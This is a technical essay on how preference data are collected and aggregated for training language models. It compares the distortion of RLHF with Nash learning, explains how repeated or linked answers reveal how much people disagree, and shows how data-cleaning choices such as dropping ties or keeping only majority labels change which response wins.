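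These figures depend on the assumption that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling-mistake example is a reason to doubt this, since people can be very consistent about something that hardly matters. Without the assumption, the guarantees are far worse. The classical theory assumes that people always choose what they value more, and under it the distortion of any rule that picks a single winner grows at least as fast as the square of the number of alternatives. The distortion of the Borda count has no limit.

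### How much worse RLHF can be

Without a limit on how far training can move the language model, RLHF selects the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that in this case RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, or 6.42 when β is 5. They also give a formula for populations in which RLHF does badly, which gives a distortion of at least 3.48 for the same β. These results also apply to direct preference optimization.

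Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, narrowed the range. They proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This new bound is twice the unavoidable minimum, or 5.07 when β is 5. The old bound is the square of that minimum, so the new one is lower only when the minimum is above 2, which requires β to be above about 3.8. Alipour and Goyal assume full rankings, in which every pair counts equally. But because the bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, adding copies of some responses can imitate a comparison distribution in which those responses come up more often.

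They prove the same bound for the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the answers to each pair with the majority's choice before training, which leads to the Copeland rule. By contrast, choosing the response that most people name as their favourite can produce a much lower average benefit. Suppose there are 100 responses and β is 5. If 2% of people gain 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while 98% gain 1 from each of the other 99 responses, the majority splits its votes and the minority's preferred response wins. That response gives an average benefit of 0.02, while any of the others would give 0.98, which is 49 times as much.

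RLHF's bound also fails once the developer limits drift from the starting model, as developers usually do. Distortion then compares the trained model with the best model within the limit. Imagine that the developer collects comparisons mainly from an older model that nearly always gives the panicking user a checklist, while the model in training writes almost only blunt and warm replies. In a new hypothetical population with β = 5:

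| | Blunt | Warm | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit to 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Share preferring it to the checklist | 3.7% | 4.6% | |

If 98% of the responses drawn for comparison are checklists, 1% are warm replies and 1% are blunt ones, the warm reply scores higher than the blunt one. The 96% almost always choose the checklist over either alternative, so their preference for blunt over warm barely affects the scores. The checklist scores highest of all, but the drift limit keeps the new model from writing it often. Training therefore favours the warm reply, although the blunt one gives nearly five times the benefit and 70% of people prefer it. Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. They don't know whether RLHF does better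 when the comparisons come from the starting model.

The worst results come from correlated pairs, in which the choice of the first response affects which response it faces. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three groups of equal size. With β = 5, it begins like this:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average benefit | Share preferring it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
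| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

At each step in the chain, two groups gain a little and one loses all the benefit it had. A majority prefers each new response to the last, but the average benefit keeps falling, and gets arbitrarily close to zero if the chain is long enough. If the developer compares almost only neighbouring responses, the reward model gives the last response the highest score. RLHF's distortion is then unbounded, even without a limit on drift. 56% of people prefer the first response to the fourth, but direct comparisons of the two are rare, so training gives them little weight.

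A developer who tests each version of a chatbot only against its predecessor collects this kind of data. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, which showed new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Choosing a lottery instead of a score

Nash learning from human feedback uses the same comparisons but doesn't give each response a score. The developer first trains a model to predict, for any two responses, what share of people would prefer the first. Training then works like a game between two players, where each chooses a way of responding to prompts and wins whenever people prefer its response to the opponent's. The goal is a way of responding that no opponent can beat more than half the time, on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that in practice the language model plays against versions of itself,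 and training penalizes both players for drifting from the starting model.

With a fixed list of responses and no limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery, an idea that Halpern and colleagues trace to Kreweras and Fishburn. It assigns each response a probability so that, on average, a response drawn from the lottery at least ties with any alternative. The 23 people in the first example preferred the blunt reply A to the warm reply B by one vote, B to the checklist C by three, and C to A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against A, for instance, its average margin in votes is

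(7/11) × (−1) + (1/11) × 7 = 0

and it ties with B and C in the same way. C won the Borda count, but it gets the smallest share of the lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the example with the rambling reply, Nash learning would therefore choose the blunt reply no matter how often the developer's model rambled. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change how much probability the other responses get, but adding near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how similar they are.

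Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has exactly the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from one answer per person. Their argument is short. Take one person, and let u be their benefit from the lottery's response and v their benefit from the best response for the population. When β is 5, the curve always satisfies

P(person prefers the lottery's response) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 × u − 0.493 × v

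Here 1.25 is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, and 0.493 is how far the chance rises above one half when the gap is 1. When we average over everyone, u becomes the average welfare of the lottery and v becomes that of the best response. The best response can't beat the lottery, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The best response's average welfare is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493, or about 2.53, times the lottery's.

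How often the developer compared each pair doesn't enter into this argument, and neither does the drift limit, as long as the best alternative has to respect the same limit. For β = 5, the results are:

| Conditions | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, no limit on drift | Between 3.48 and 5.07 | 2.53 |
| Independent pairs, drift limited | Can grow exponentially with β | 2.53 |
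| Correlated pairs | No bound | 2.53 |

### How far a better rule can go

These results are a serious argument against overemphasizing data collection. Changing the rule for combining the same comparisons can turn an unlimited loss into a limited one. Developers who use Nash learning can also worry much less about which pairs they compared.

But the guarantee assumes that the developer knows every pair's vote share accurately. If a response is rarely compared with others, estimating its vote shares takes far more data. The guarantee also covers only the responses in the candidate set, so it doesn't help the grieving user whose options are all secular. No rule can reduce the 2.53, because the data lack the information needed to do so. To reduce it, the developer has to collect something else or assume more about people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues do both in models where each person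 values a response by a weighted sum of its features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are then enough to maximize average welfare or any other measure of collective benefit.

A developer can also record who answered. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that learns from one comparison per person and a list of the possibly overlapping groups each person belongs to. The chatbot can then respond differently to different groups. They prove that as data accumulates, the method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the drift limit allows the chatbot to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

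Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both figures suggest that distortion in real populations can be much lower than in the worst case. However, if knowing people's groups doesn't help predict what they value, the worst-case bound is the same as before.

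Asking each person about more pairs doesn't necessarily help either. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds for any rule that seldom picks an alternative that loses to every other by a majority, such as the Borda count or maximal lotteries. In the proof, the special response narrowly loses to every other, so these rules seldom pick it even though it does the most good. A rule that used information about how each person's answers fit together might identify it.

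### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question can reveal how strongly a person feels, because someone with a lot at stake should choose more consistently. Consider again the population in which X is better by 0.18, and its mirror image, in which Y is:

| Answers per person | Outcome | If X is better | If Y is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Chooses X | 50% | 50% |
| Two | Chooses X both times | 36.4% | 36.4% |
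| | Chooses Y both times | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Three | Chooses X every time | 32.6% | 26.6% |
| | Chooses Y every time | 26.6% | 32.6% |

Two answers per person show that people aren't all indifferent, since only 25% of indifferent people would choose X twice, but it takes three to show which response is better.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each person must compare the same two AI models on the same task to rank models by average welfare. If Δ is the smallest gap in average welfare between any two models, a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is both necessary and sufficient. The lower limit generalizes the table above. For any number of repeats, two populations can produce identical data even though their average welfare ranks the models in opposite orders. If the gap in average welfare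 between the models is large enough to matter, the developer needs more repeats.

The obvious method needs far more repeats. A developer could estimate each person's gap from how often they chose each model, cap the estimate at 1 in either direction, and average over people. But if someone's true gap is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high. This bias shrinks slowly as repeats are added, so the number required grows in proportion to 1/Δ².

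Two of Aiyer and Shao's better methods use a different formula for a person's gap. If p is the chance that the person chooses the first model, then

gap = (1/β) × Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here p^k is the chance that the person chooses the first model k times in a row. The developer can estimate this chance directly from the answers. With d repeats, the developer can estimate the first d terms, and the sum of the remaining terms shrinks exponentially as d grows.

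One of these methods randomly chooses the number of repeats for each person. It usually chooses only a few, and gives later terms extra weight to make up for how rarely it reaches them. In simulations with five models, the average number of repeats stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the gap Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002, although some people had to answer many more times. Each halving of Δ also requires roughly four times as many people.

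Aiyer and Shao treat β as fixed and known, which hides how many more answers each person may have to give when people choose sharply. Their proof for the randomized method reduces the bias to an eighth of Δ. If Δ is 0.18, their formula allows up to 10 repeats per person when β is 1, but more than 300 when β is 5. Someone who picks the better model 99.3% of the time has to answer many times before making a mistake that shows how large the gap is.

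The theory also assumes that each repeated answer is an independent choice, but people remember what they said. If they just repeat their first answer, 300 answers give no more information than one. The experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because Aiyer and Shao simulated all the repeated answers, some of them using preferences estimated from LMArena votes. Existing data contains few repeats. The early LMArena dataset they cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one question. A developer could space the repeats weeks apart, or have both models write new responses to the same prompt each time, but then some of the inconsistency would come from changes in the person or the responses.

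## What is needed to learn how people disagree

A developer who wants the highest average benefit needs to know how strongly people feel. To protect minorities or represent several groups, the developer also needs to know how benefits differ between people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the population and 1 point to the other half. Both average 2 points. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together, is higher for the even response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the average also ranks the even response higher, at 2 points against 1.5. To apply either rule, a developer has to know that the uneven response divides people.

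### Three populations behind one even split

Suppose thousands of people each choose once between a blunt and a warm reply. The developer doesn't record who gave which answer, and each reply gets half the votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this result.

| Population | How each person answers | A sensible reaction |
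|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Prefers the blunt reply on half of occasions and the warm one on the rest | Average the answers |
| Two firm camps | Always picks the same reply, and each camp has half the people | Offer both styles |
| Unable to compare | Has no preference, but guesses because the form requires an answer | Ask a better question |

No statistical test can use single forced choices to distinguish these populations. For any two of them, a test that guesses which one produced the choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two.

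An uneven vote is just as ambiguous. If the warm reply gets 70% of the votes, everyone may pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always pick it and 30% never. Or 40% may always pick it while the other 60% guess because they can't compare the replies.

This assumes that people without a preference pick each reply equally often. Suppose half the population has no preference and picks the left-hand reply 70% of the time, while the other half is evenly divided. The left-hand reply wins by 60% to 40%, even though equal numbers of people prefer each reply. Showing the replies in random order removes this error.

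### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan and colleagues ask some people the same question again to separate lasting differences from changeable answers. Choosing the warm reply scores +1, and choosing the blunt one scores −1. A person's lean is the average score they would get if they answered many times. Someone who picks the warm reply 90% of the time has a lean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these leans across the population. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the population always picks the warm reply and the other half always picks the blunt one.

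The developer can't observe anyone's lean, but two answers from each person are enough to calculate the variance.

1. If a person with lean m answers twice, and the answers are independent, the product of the two scores is m × m on average.
2. Averaging these products over many people gives the average of m².
3. The variance of m is the average of m² minus the square of the average of m.

Therefore

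persistent disagreement = average of (first score × second score) − (average score)²

Statisticians call the right-hand side the covariance of the two answers. The developer can also calculate it from how often people disagree:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which people disagree with themselves)

Suppose two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time, and a person who answers twice gives different answers 20% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56. A disagreement rate of 48% corresponds to a vote of 60% to 40%, for which persistent disagreement would reach its maximum of 0.96 if nobody ever changed their answer.

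Even with this information, different populations could produce the same figures. If the warm reply is ahead, it could be that 63% of people pick it 89% of the time and the other 37% pick it 11% of the time. Or it could be that 40% always pick the warm reply, 20% always pick the blunt one, and 40% can't compare the two and guess.

### Letting people decline to choose

The developer can distinguish these two populations by letting people answer "neither". Nobody would choose it in the population where everyone has a preference, and 40% would choose it in the other. But a single answer from each person doesn't show whether their disagreement is persistent. If 40% choose warm, 20% choose blunt and 40% choose neither, there may be three groups whose members always give the same answer, or each person's answer may vary at random with those probabilities.

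| What the developer collects | Average lean | Persistent disagreement | Share with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | Yes | No | No |
| Forced choices, with some people answering twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| One choice per person, with "neither" allowed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated choices and a "neither" option | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people can answer "neither" both times, the developer also learns whether the same people keep declining and whether they tend to prefer one reply when they do choose. If people who often decline tend to prefer the blunt reply, dropping their "neither" answers will make the warm reply look more popular than it is.

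Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on simulated populations, where "neither" always means that a person has no preference. Real respondents may also click it to save effort. Some persistent disagreement may come from different interpretations of a word such as "helpful" rather than from different values.

### When people remember their first answer

The calculation needs independent answers, so it fails if people remember what they said, as do other methods that repeat questions. If everyone is undecided, guesses the first time and later repeats the guess from memory, nobody disagrees with themselves, so the formula gives 1, the same as for two camps with firm opinions.

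The error can be large even if only some people remember their first answer. Suppose people would disagree with themselves 40% of the time if nobody remembered, so that persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.16. If half of them repeat their first answer from memory, the observed rate falls to 20%, and the formula gives 0.56.

A longer gap between the answers can cause the opposite error, because persistent disagreement looks smaller if people change their minds in between. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), respondents rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

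Preferences may be less stable than judgements of similarity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the clear ones to test their models. In forced choices, two people chosen at random disagree at most half the time, so if people disagreed with themselves 32% of the time, persistent disagreement could be at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. This limit is a rough guide because these respondents could also answer "about the same".

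Few datasets allow such a check. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely judges the same response twice. In Community Alignment, several people judged the same items, so researchers can measure how often people disagree with each other, but not how often someone would answer differently if asked again.

### What one comparison reveals in a linear model

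A developer can also learn about disagreement without repeating questions, by assuming more about how preferences work. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues use the model described earlier, in which each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features. With two features, warmth and detail,

benefit = (weight on warmth × warmth) + (weight on detail × detail)

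A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature. On a chart with one axis for each feature, a person's weights form an arrow pointing towards the responses they like. Every arrow has length 1, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall. People always choose the response that benefits them more. The developer can find two responses that differ in any direction on the chart, such as one that is warmer but less detailed than the other.

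Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average preference.

1. The developer asks each person one question in a random direction, and records an arrow of length 1 pointing from the rejected response towards the chosen one.
2. Take someone who values only warmth. The recorded arrow always points towards more warmth, but it is as likely to point towards more detail as towards less. Averaged over all possible questions, the detail cancels out, leaving an arrow in the same direction as the person's own.
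3. By symmetry, the remaining arrow has the same length for everyone. With two features, its length is about 0.64.
4. Averaging over the population therefore gives 0.64 times the average of everyone's arrows, and the developer divides by 0.64.

The average arrow determines the average benefit of any response, including responses that nobody has judged.

The average of people's preferences doesn't show how much they differ. For example, one population might care only about warmth, with half wanting more and half wanting less, while another is split the same way over detail. Any question will divide either population evenly, because the two halves always choose opposite answers. If each person's preferences are represented as an arrow, the average arrow has zero length in both populations.

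Yet the best reply may depend on what people disagree about. Suppose the developer has a very warm reply with an average amount of detail, and a very detailed reply of average warmth. If people are split over warmth, the warm reply pleases half of them and annoys the rest, while the detailed one leaves everyone indifferent. If they are split over detail, the reverse is true. A rule that penalizes uneven benefits would choose the detailed reply in the first case and the warm reply in the second, but the developer can't tell which case applies from one answer per person.

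### What a second comparison adds

Two answers from each person solve this. Suppose everyone answers these questions:

- Do you prefer a warmer, slightly more detailed reply to a colder, slightly less detailed one?
- Do you prefer a warmer, slightly less detailed reply to a colder, slightly more detailed one?

| Population | Picks the warmer reply in each question | Picks it both times | Picks it once | Never picks it |
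|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split over warmth | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Split over detail | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The totals for each question are identical, so the developer can see the difference only by comparing each person's answers across the questions. The second question doesn't help unless the developer records which answers came from the same person.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, including their variance. A comparison puts a person's arrow and the exact opposite arrow on different sides. Single answers can therefore reveal the population average only of quantities that change sign when an arrow reverses, such as a weight or its cube, and not of quantities that stay the same, such as a squared weight. But the square is the weight times itself, and the fourth power is the weight times its cube, and two answers from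 the same person reveal the averages of such products.

One graded comparison per person can also identify the whole distribution of preferences. Suppose the developer asks whether a warmer reply is much better than a colder one with the same amount of detail. In a group split evenly over warmth, half say yes, while in a group split over detail, nobody does. This works because people with exactly opposite preferences no longer have to give opposite answers. Both can say no if neither cares much about the difference between the replies.

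The method requires a stronger assumption, that "much better" means the same gap in benefit to everyone. The developer also has to control how far apart the two responses are and the direction in which they differ. Ge and colleagues don't calculate how many people this method would need.

A developer who knows the distribution of people's weights can calculate how evenly any response spreads its benefits, or choose a small set of responses so that most people like at least one. Some goals need much less information. Ge and colleagues' formula shows that the average and variance of the weights are enough to estimate a response's Nash welfare, expressed as a geometric mean, to within about 4% if everyone's benefit from the response lies between 1 and 4 points.

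### Why this does not contradict the limit on average benefit

These results assume that everyone's arrow has the same length, that benefits are a weighted sum of features, and that the developer chooses the questions. These assumptions explain why the results don't contradict the proof that one answer per person can leave average benefit far below the best achievable level, whatever the rule.

In the earlier example of an even vote, 32% of people gained 1 point from response X and 68% gained 0.2 points from response Y. If everyone's arrow has the same length, people with little at stake in one comparison must have more at stake in another. Because the same weights determine benefits in every comparison, questions in other directions show what those people care about. Without these assumptions, knowing how someone feels about other responses may not help measure what they would gain from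 X.

If the equal-length assumption is false, the method can choose the wrong response. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −1 on warmth, 40% have a weight of 5, and nobody cares about anything else. The true average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 1.4, so a warm reply is best. But people who always choose the response they prefer give the same answers whether their weight is 5 or 1, so the method estimates −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and chooses a cold reply. Like the rescaled ratings described earlier, the method gives everyone equal influence, even when some people have more at stake.

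Ge and colleagues show that their results also hold when people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis had studied that case in 2025 and had also found that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response is better under a more egalitarian rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods, based on the three researchers' work, that infer hidden groups from people's answers and train a separate model for each group.

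### What linked answers allow a developer to estimate

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, caution that such methods are not guaranteed to succeed and that identifying groups requires further assumptions. They study what a developer can learn without the equal-length assumption, using a model in which people belong to types with different preferences. Without information about who answered, there is still no method that can reliably rank responses by average benefit, and most practical methods also can't estimate how much the benefit gap between two responses varies across people.

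One of their examples involves summaries of different lengths, with a third of the population in each type.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to people who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Benefit to people who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to people who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 50.3% of people choose the medium summary over the long one, and the same share choose it over the short one. RLHF therefore favours the medium summary, although it has the lowest average benefit and nobody wants it much.

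To estimate how much people differ, the developer needs pairs of answers from the same person, but the two answers can be to different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one person will choose the first response in both of two comparisons. They then give the model the same comparison twice. If p is a person's chance of choosing the first response, the model's prediction estimates the average of p² across people. Subtracting the square of the average of p gives the variance of p. The developer can then use the choice curve to convert this into an approximate variance of benefit.

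Nobody answers the same question twice, so people can't repeat an answer from memory. However, the model learns only from pairs of different questions, and it must still correctly predict how people would answer a repeated question.

Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance to correct direct preference optimization. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary training favoured a compromise, while corrected training favoured the responses with the highest average benefit. The correction is only approximate, and the variance shows how much people differ but not which side has more at stake.

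Shirali and colleagues also tested what a developer could do with an answer from every type of user. They simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average benefit across users, and a model trained only on answers that all three types shared did so for 93.9%. Each shared answer required at least three individual ones, so the extra data may explain some of the gain. Using only unanimous answers also discards the rest of the data. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing every user's type.

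### Choosing the best of three

A developer can learn something about how preferences for different responses are related from a single answer if people choose among three responses instead of two. Suppose two replies are warm, one is blunt, and every pair splits the population evenly. These splits could occur whether tastes for the two warm replies are unrelated or people who like one also tend to like the other.

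| | First warm reply is best | Second warm reply is best | Blunt reply is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes unrelated | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Tastes for the warm replies nearly identical | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If each person likes the two warm replies about equally, half of people choose the blunt reply and the other half split between the warm ones. Pairwise votes are 50-50 in both rows, so they can't show whether people's tastes for the two warm replies are related.

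In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the benefits of different responses follow bell curves that may be correlated. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise votes. They also prove that votes for the best of three identify the averages and correlations, apart from a common shift or change of scale that changes nobody's choices.

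The extra information is about order. If a person ranks the second warm reply above the blunt one, either the second warm reply is their favourite or the first one is. Therefore

share ranking first warm, second warm, blunt = share preferring second warm to blunt − share choosing second warm as best of three

With nearly identical tastes, this is 50% − 25% = 25%. With unrelated tastes, it is 50% − 33% = 17%.

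This method doesn't require the developer to link answers, but it can't distinguish lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood. If everyone wanted warmth half the time and bluntness the other half, the votes would be the same as if half of the people always wanted warmth and the rest always wanted bluntness.

### Storing respondent codes

Most other ways of measuring disagreement require the developer to know which answers came from the same person. A respondent code, such as a random number in place of a name, is enough. Storing one takes none of the respondent's time, but Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep such identifiers. If nobody records the codes when people answer, the developer may not be able to reconstruct them later.

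Codes also create a privacy risk. A hundred linked answers may reveal someone's religion, politics and health worries, even if a single answer about a chatbot's tone reveals little. Removing the name doesn't make such a record anonymous. Twenty choices between two options can form more than a million patterns, so a long record may be unique. Someone who knows a few of a colleague's answers, or recognizes a story in a prompt the colleague wrote, could identify the colleague's record and read the rest of it.

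A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the full records private and releasing only the results. If other researchers need the answers, the developer can release each person's answers in pairs, with a new code for each pair. This keeps the information needed to estimate persistent disagreement but breaks up the longer record. It would be safer to release the same number of pairs for everyone than to attach weights that give everyone equal influence, because an unusually small weight could expose a very active respondent. With only pairs, researchers would lose any pattern that takes three or more answers from one person to see, including some evidence of how strongly people feel.

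### More people or more answers from each

Repeated answers also use part of the budget. Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 answers about one pair of replies, in the population with a 60-40 vote and persistent disagreement of 0.56. If repeated answers are independent, the 95% margins of error are approximately as follows.

| Plan | Margin for the vote | Margin for persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|
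| 1,000 people answer once | ±3.0 points | No estimate |
| 800 people answer once and 100 answer twice | ±3.2 points | ±0.16 |
| 500 people answer twice | ±3.8 points | ±0.07 |

A second answer from the same person adds less information about the vote than an answer from someone new, because the first answer partly predicts it. Asking a small group the same question again reduces accuracy only slightly, and Saravanan and colleagues have this design in mind. The 100 people would be enough to distinguish 0.56 from 0, but not from 0.45.

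Classifying a single question with high confidence can take much more data. Saravanan and colleagues give a formula for how many answers are enough to choose correctly between averaging, personalizing and asking again. If persistent disagreement and the share with no preference are each at least 0.2 away from the developer's cut-offs, about 15,300 single forced choices, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 answers with a "neither" option are enough for 95% confidence. These numbers are for the worst case, so fewer answers will often do.

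A developer with thousands of prompts can't collect that much for each one, but can still estimate the average persistent disagreement across all of them. This only requires two people to answer each question in a random sample, and one of them to answer it again later. The developer then compares how often two people's answers differ across the sample with how often the same person's answer changes.

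If the developer is willing to rely on Ge and colleagues' model, the second answer can be to a new question. The number of people needed to estimate the average weights then grows in proportion to the number of features, and the number needed to estimate the variance grows only slightly faster. But halving the guaranteed error still takes 16 times as many people for a score that penalizes uneven benefits, compared with four times as many for the average benefit.

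Asking each person more questions can greatly reduce the number of people needed to estimate finer details of the distribution. Ge and colleagues give an upper bound on the number needed to estimate averages of fourth powers. With ten features, the bound contains a factor of 10², or 100, if each person answers four questions, and 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion, if each answers only two. A better method might need far fewer people than either bound, but nobody could run a survey on the scale of the second.

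## Turning stored answers into input for a rule

The developer has to convert the stored answers into a form that the training program accepts. People may have ranked nine responses, skipped most of the questions or declared a tie, but a reward model usually trains on a list of pairs with one winner each. The same answers can produce a different top-ranked response depending on how the developer converts them.

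### Splitting rankings into pairs

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often turn rankings into pairwise choices. A ranking of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four becomes six choices and a ranking of nine becomes 36. If the developer pools all the pairs, one person who ranked nine responses counts as much as six people who each ranked four.

Suppose one person likes short replies and ranks nine of them from shortest to longest, while five people who like long replies each rank four from longest to shortest. Splitting the rankings into pairs and pooling them gives 36 choices for the shorter reply and 30 for the longer one, although five of the six people want long replies. If the developer divides the weight of each pair by the number of pairs in its ranking, every ranking has a total weight of 1 and long replies win by five to one.

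Equal weights suit a developer who wants to treat people equally, but a long ranking contains more information than a short one. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, and four in 24. If every order were equally likely, a ranking of nine would carry about four times as much information as a ranking of four. It covers six times as many pairs, but the information doesn't grow as fast because the pairs overlap. Anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

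### Replacing votes with majority labels

When several people judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. The earlier proof about Borda scores still applies, but majority labels turn every vote share above 50% into 100% and every share below 50% into 0%. If all opponents come up equally often, a response's average share then measures how many of them it beats, which is its Copeland score.

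In the earlier example, 55% of people ranked three replies in the order blunt, warm, rambling, and 45% ranked them warm, rambling, blunt. If the developer draws each reply equally often, the scores are:

| Data used for training | Blunt | Warm | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.317 |
| Majority labels | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The blunt reply now wins because a majority prefers it to each of the others, and it would win however often the model rambled. Whenever there is such a reply, called a Condorcet winner, majority labels prevent the comparison distribution from affecting which reply wins. However, the labels don't record the size of each majority, so the developer can't distinguish a 51% vote from a 99% vote.

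Majority labels have much less effect when only a few people judge each pair. If the same disagreement arises on many prompts and three new people judge each pair, the blunt reply wins a majority on only 57.5% of its comparisons, and the warm reply still gets the highest score. The blunt reply would take the lead only with at least 19 people per pair.

The developer could instead keep the individual answers and change the penalty used in training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes a penalty based on the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual answers. Each contradicted answer adds about the same amount to the penalty, however far apart the two scores are. In the example with 100 people, the order blunt, warm, rambling contradicts 90 pairwise preferences, while the order warm, rambling, blunt contradicts 110, so the blunt reply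 wins again.

An and colleagues also propose a penalty meant to imitate the Copeland rule. But as its curve gets steeper, this penalty too becomes nearly the same for each contradicted answer, so it approaches the Kemeny rule instead. They tested their methods only on synthetic data.

### Dropping ties and disagreements

The theorem about Borda scores still holds if a tie counts as half a vote for each response. But some training programs accept only winners, and the easiest solution is to delete the ties. Deleting them can make a preference that few people hold look strong.

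Suppose 8% of people prefer replies with bullet points, 2% prefer replies without them, and 90% see no difference. On tone, 60% prefer a warm reply and 40% a neutral one. If ties count as half votes, bullet points win 53% of the vote, which gives them a Bradley-Terry lead of log(53/47), or 0.12 points. Warmth has a lead of 0.41. A reward model that adds up these effects scores a warm reply without bullet points higher than a neutral one with them. If the developer deletes the ties, and with them the 90% of people who see no difference, bullet points win 80% of the remaining votes. Their lead rises to 1.39, and the neutral reply with bullet points now scores higher.

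Developers may also delete comparisons on which people disagree because they take disagreement as a sign of carelessness or a confusing prompt. Suppose three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. When 55% of the population prefers one response, three random people agree only 26% of the time, and 65% of those unanimous results favour the more popular response. When 80% prefer one response, the developer keeps 52% of the comparisons, and 98.5% of them favour it. The filter removes most comparisons on which people are closely divided and exaggerates the majority's preference in the rest, tripling the gap in Bradley-Terry scores that each pair implies.

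A stricter filter could hide a disagreement completely. If the developer dropped every pair on which less than 75% of the population agreed, the remaining data on the blunt, warm and rambling replies would show only that everyone prefers the warm one to the rambling one. It would contain no sign that most people like the blunt reply best. Deleting an item because it makes no sense, as OpenAI did with some of CoVal's criteria, is easier to defend than deleting it because people disagree about it.

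### Votes that nobody cast

Sometimes a developer needs answers that participants never gave. In a Taiwanese consultation about ride-sharing, held on Polis, participants submitted 197 comments but voted on fewer than 11 each on average. A developer using these votes has to decide what the other 95% would have been, or find a rule that doesn't need them.

Suppose 100 people take part in a consultation with two statements:

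| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| People who voted on it | 20 | 80 |
| People who agreed | 16 | 48 |
| Support if silence means rejection | 16% | 48% |
| Support among those who voted | 80% | 60% |
| Possible support among all 100 | 16% to 96% | 48% to 68% |

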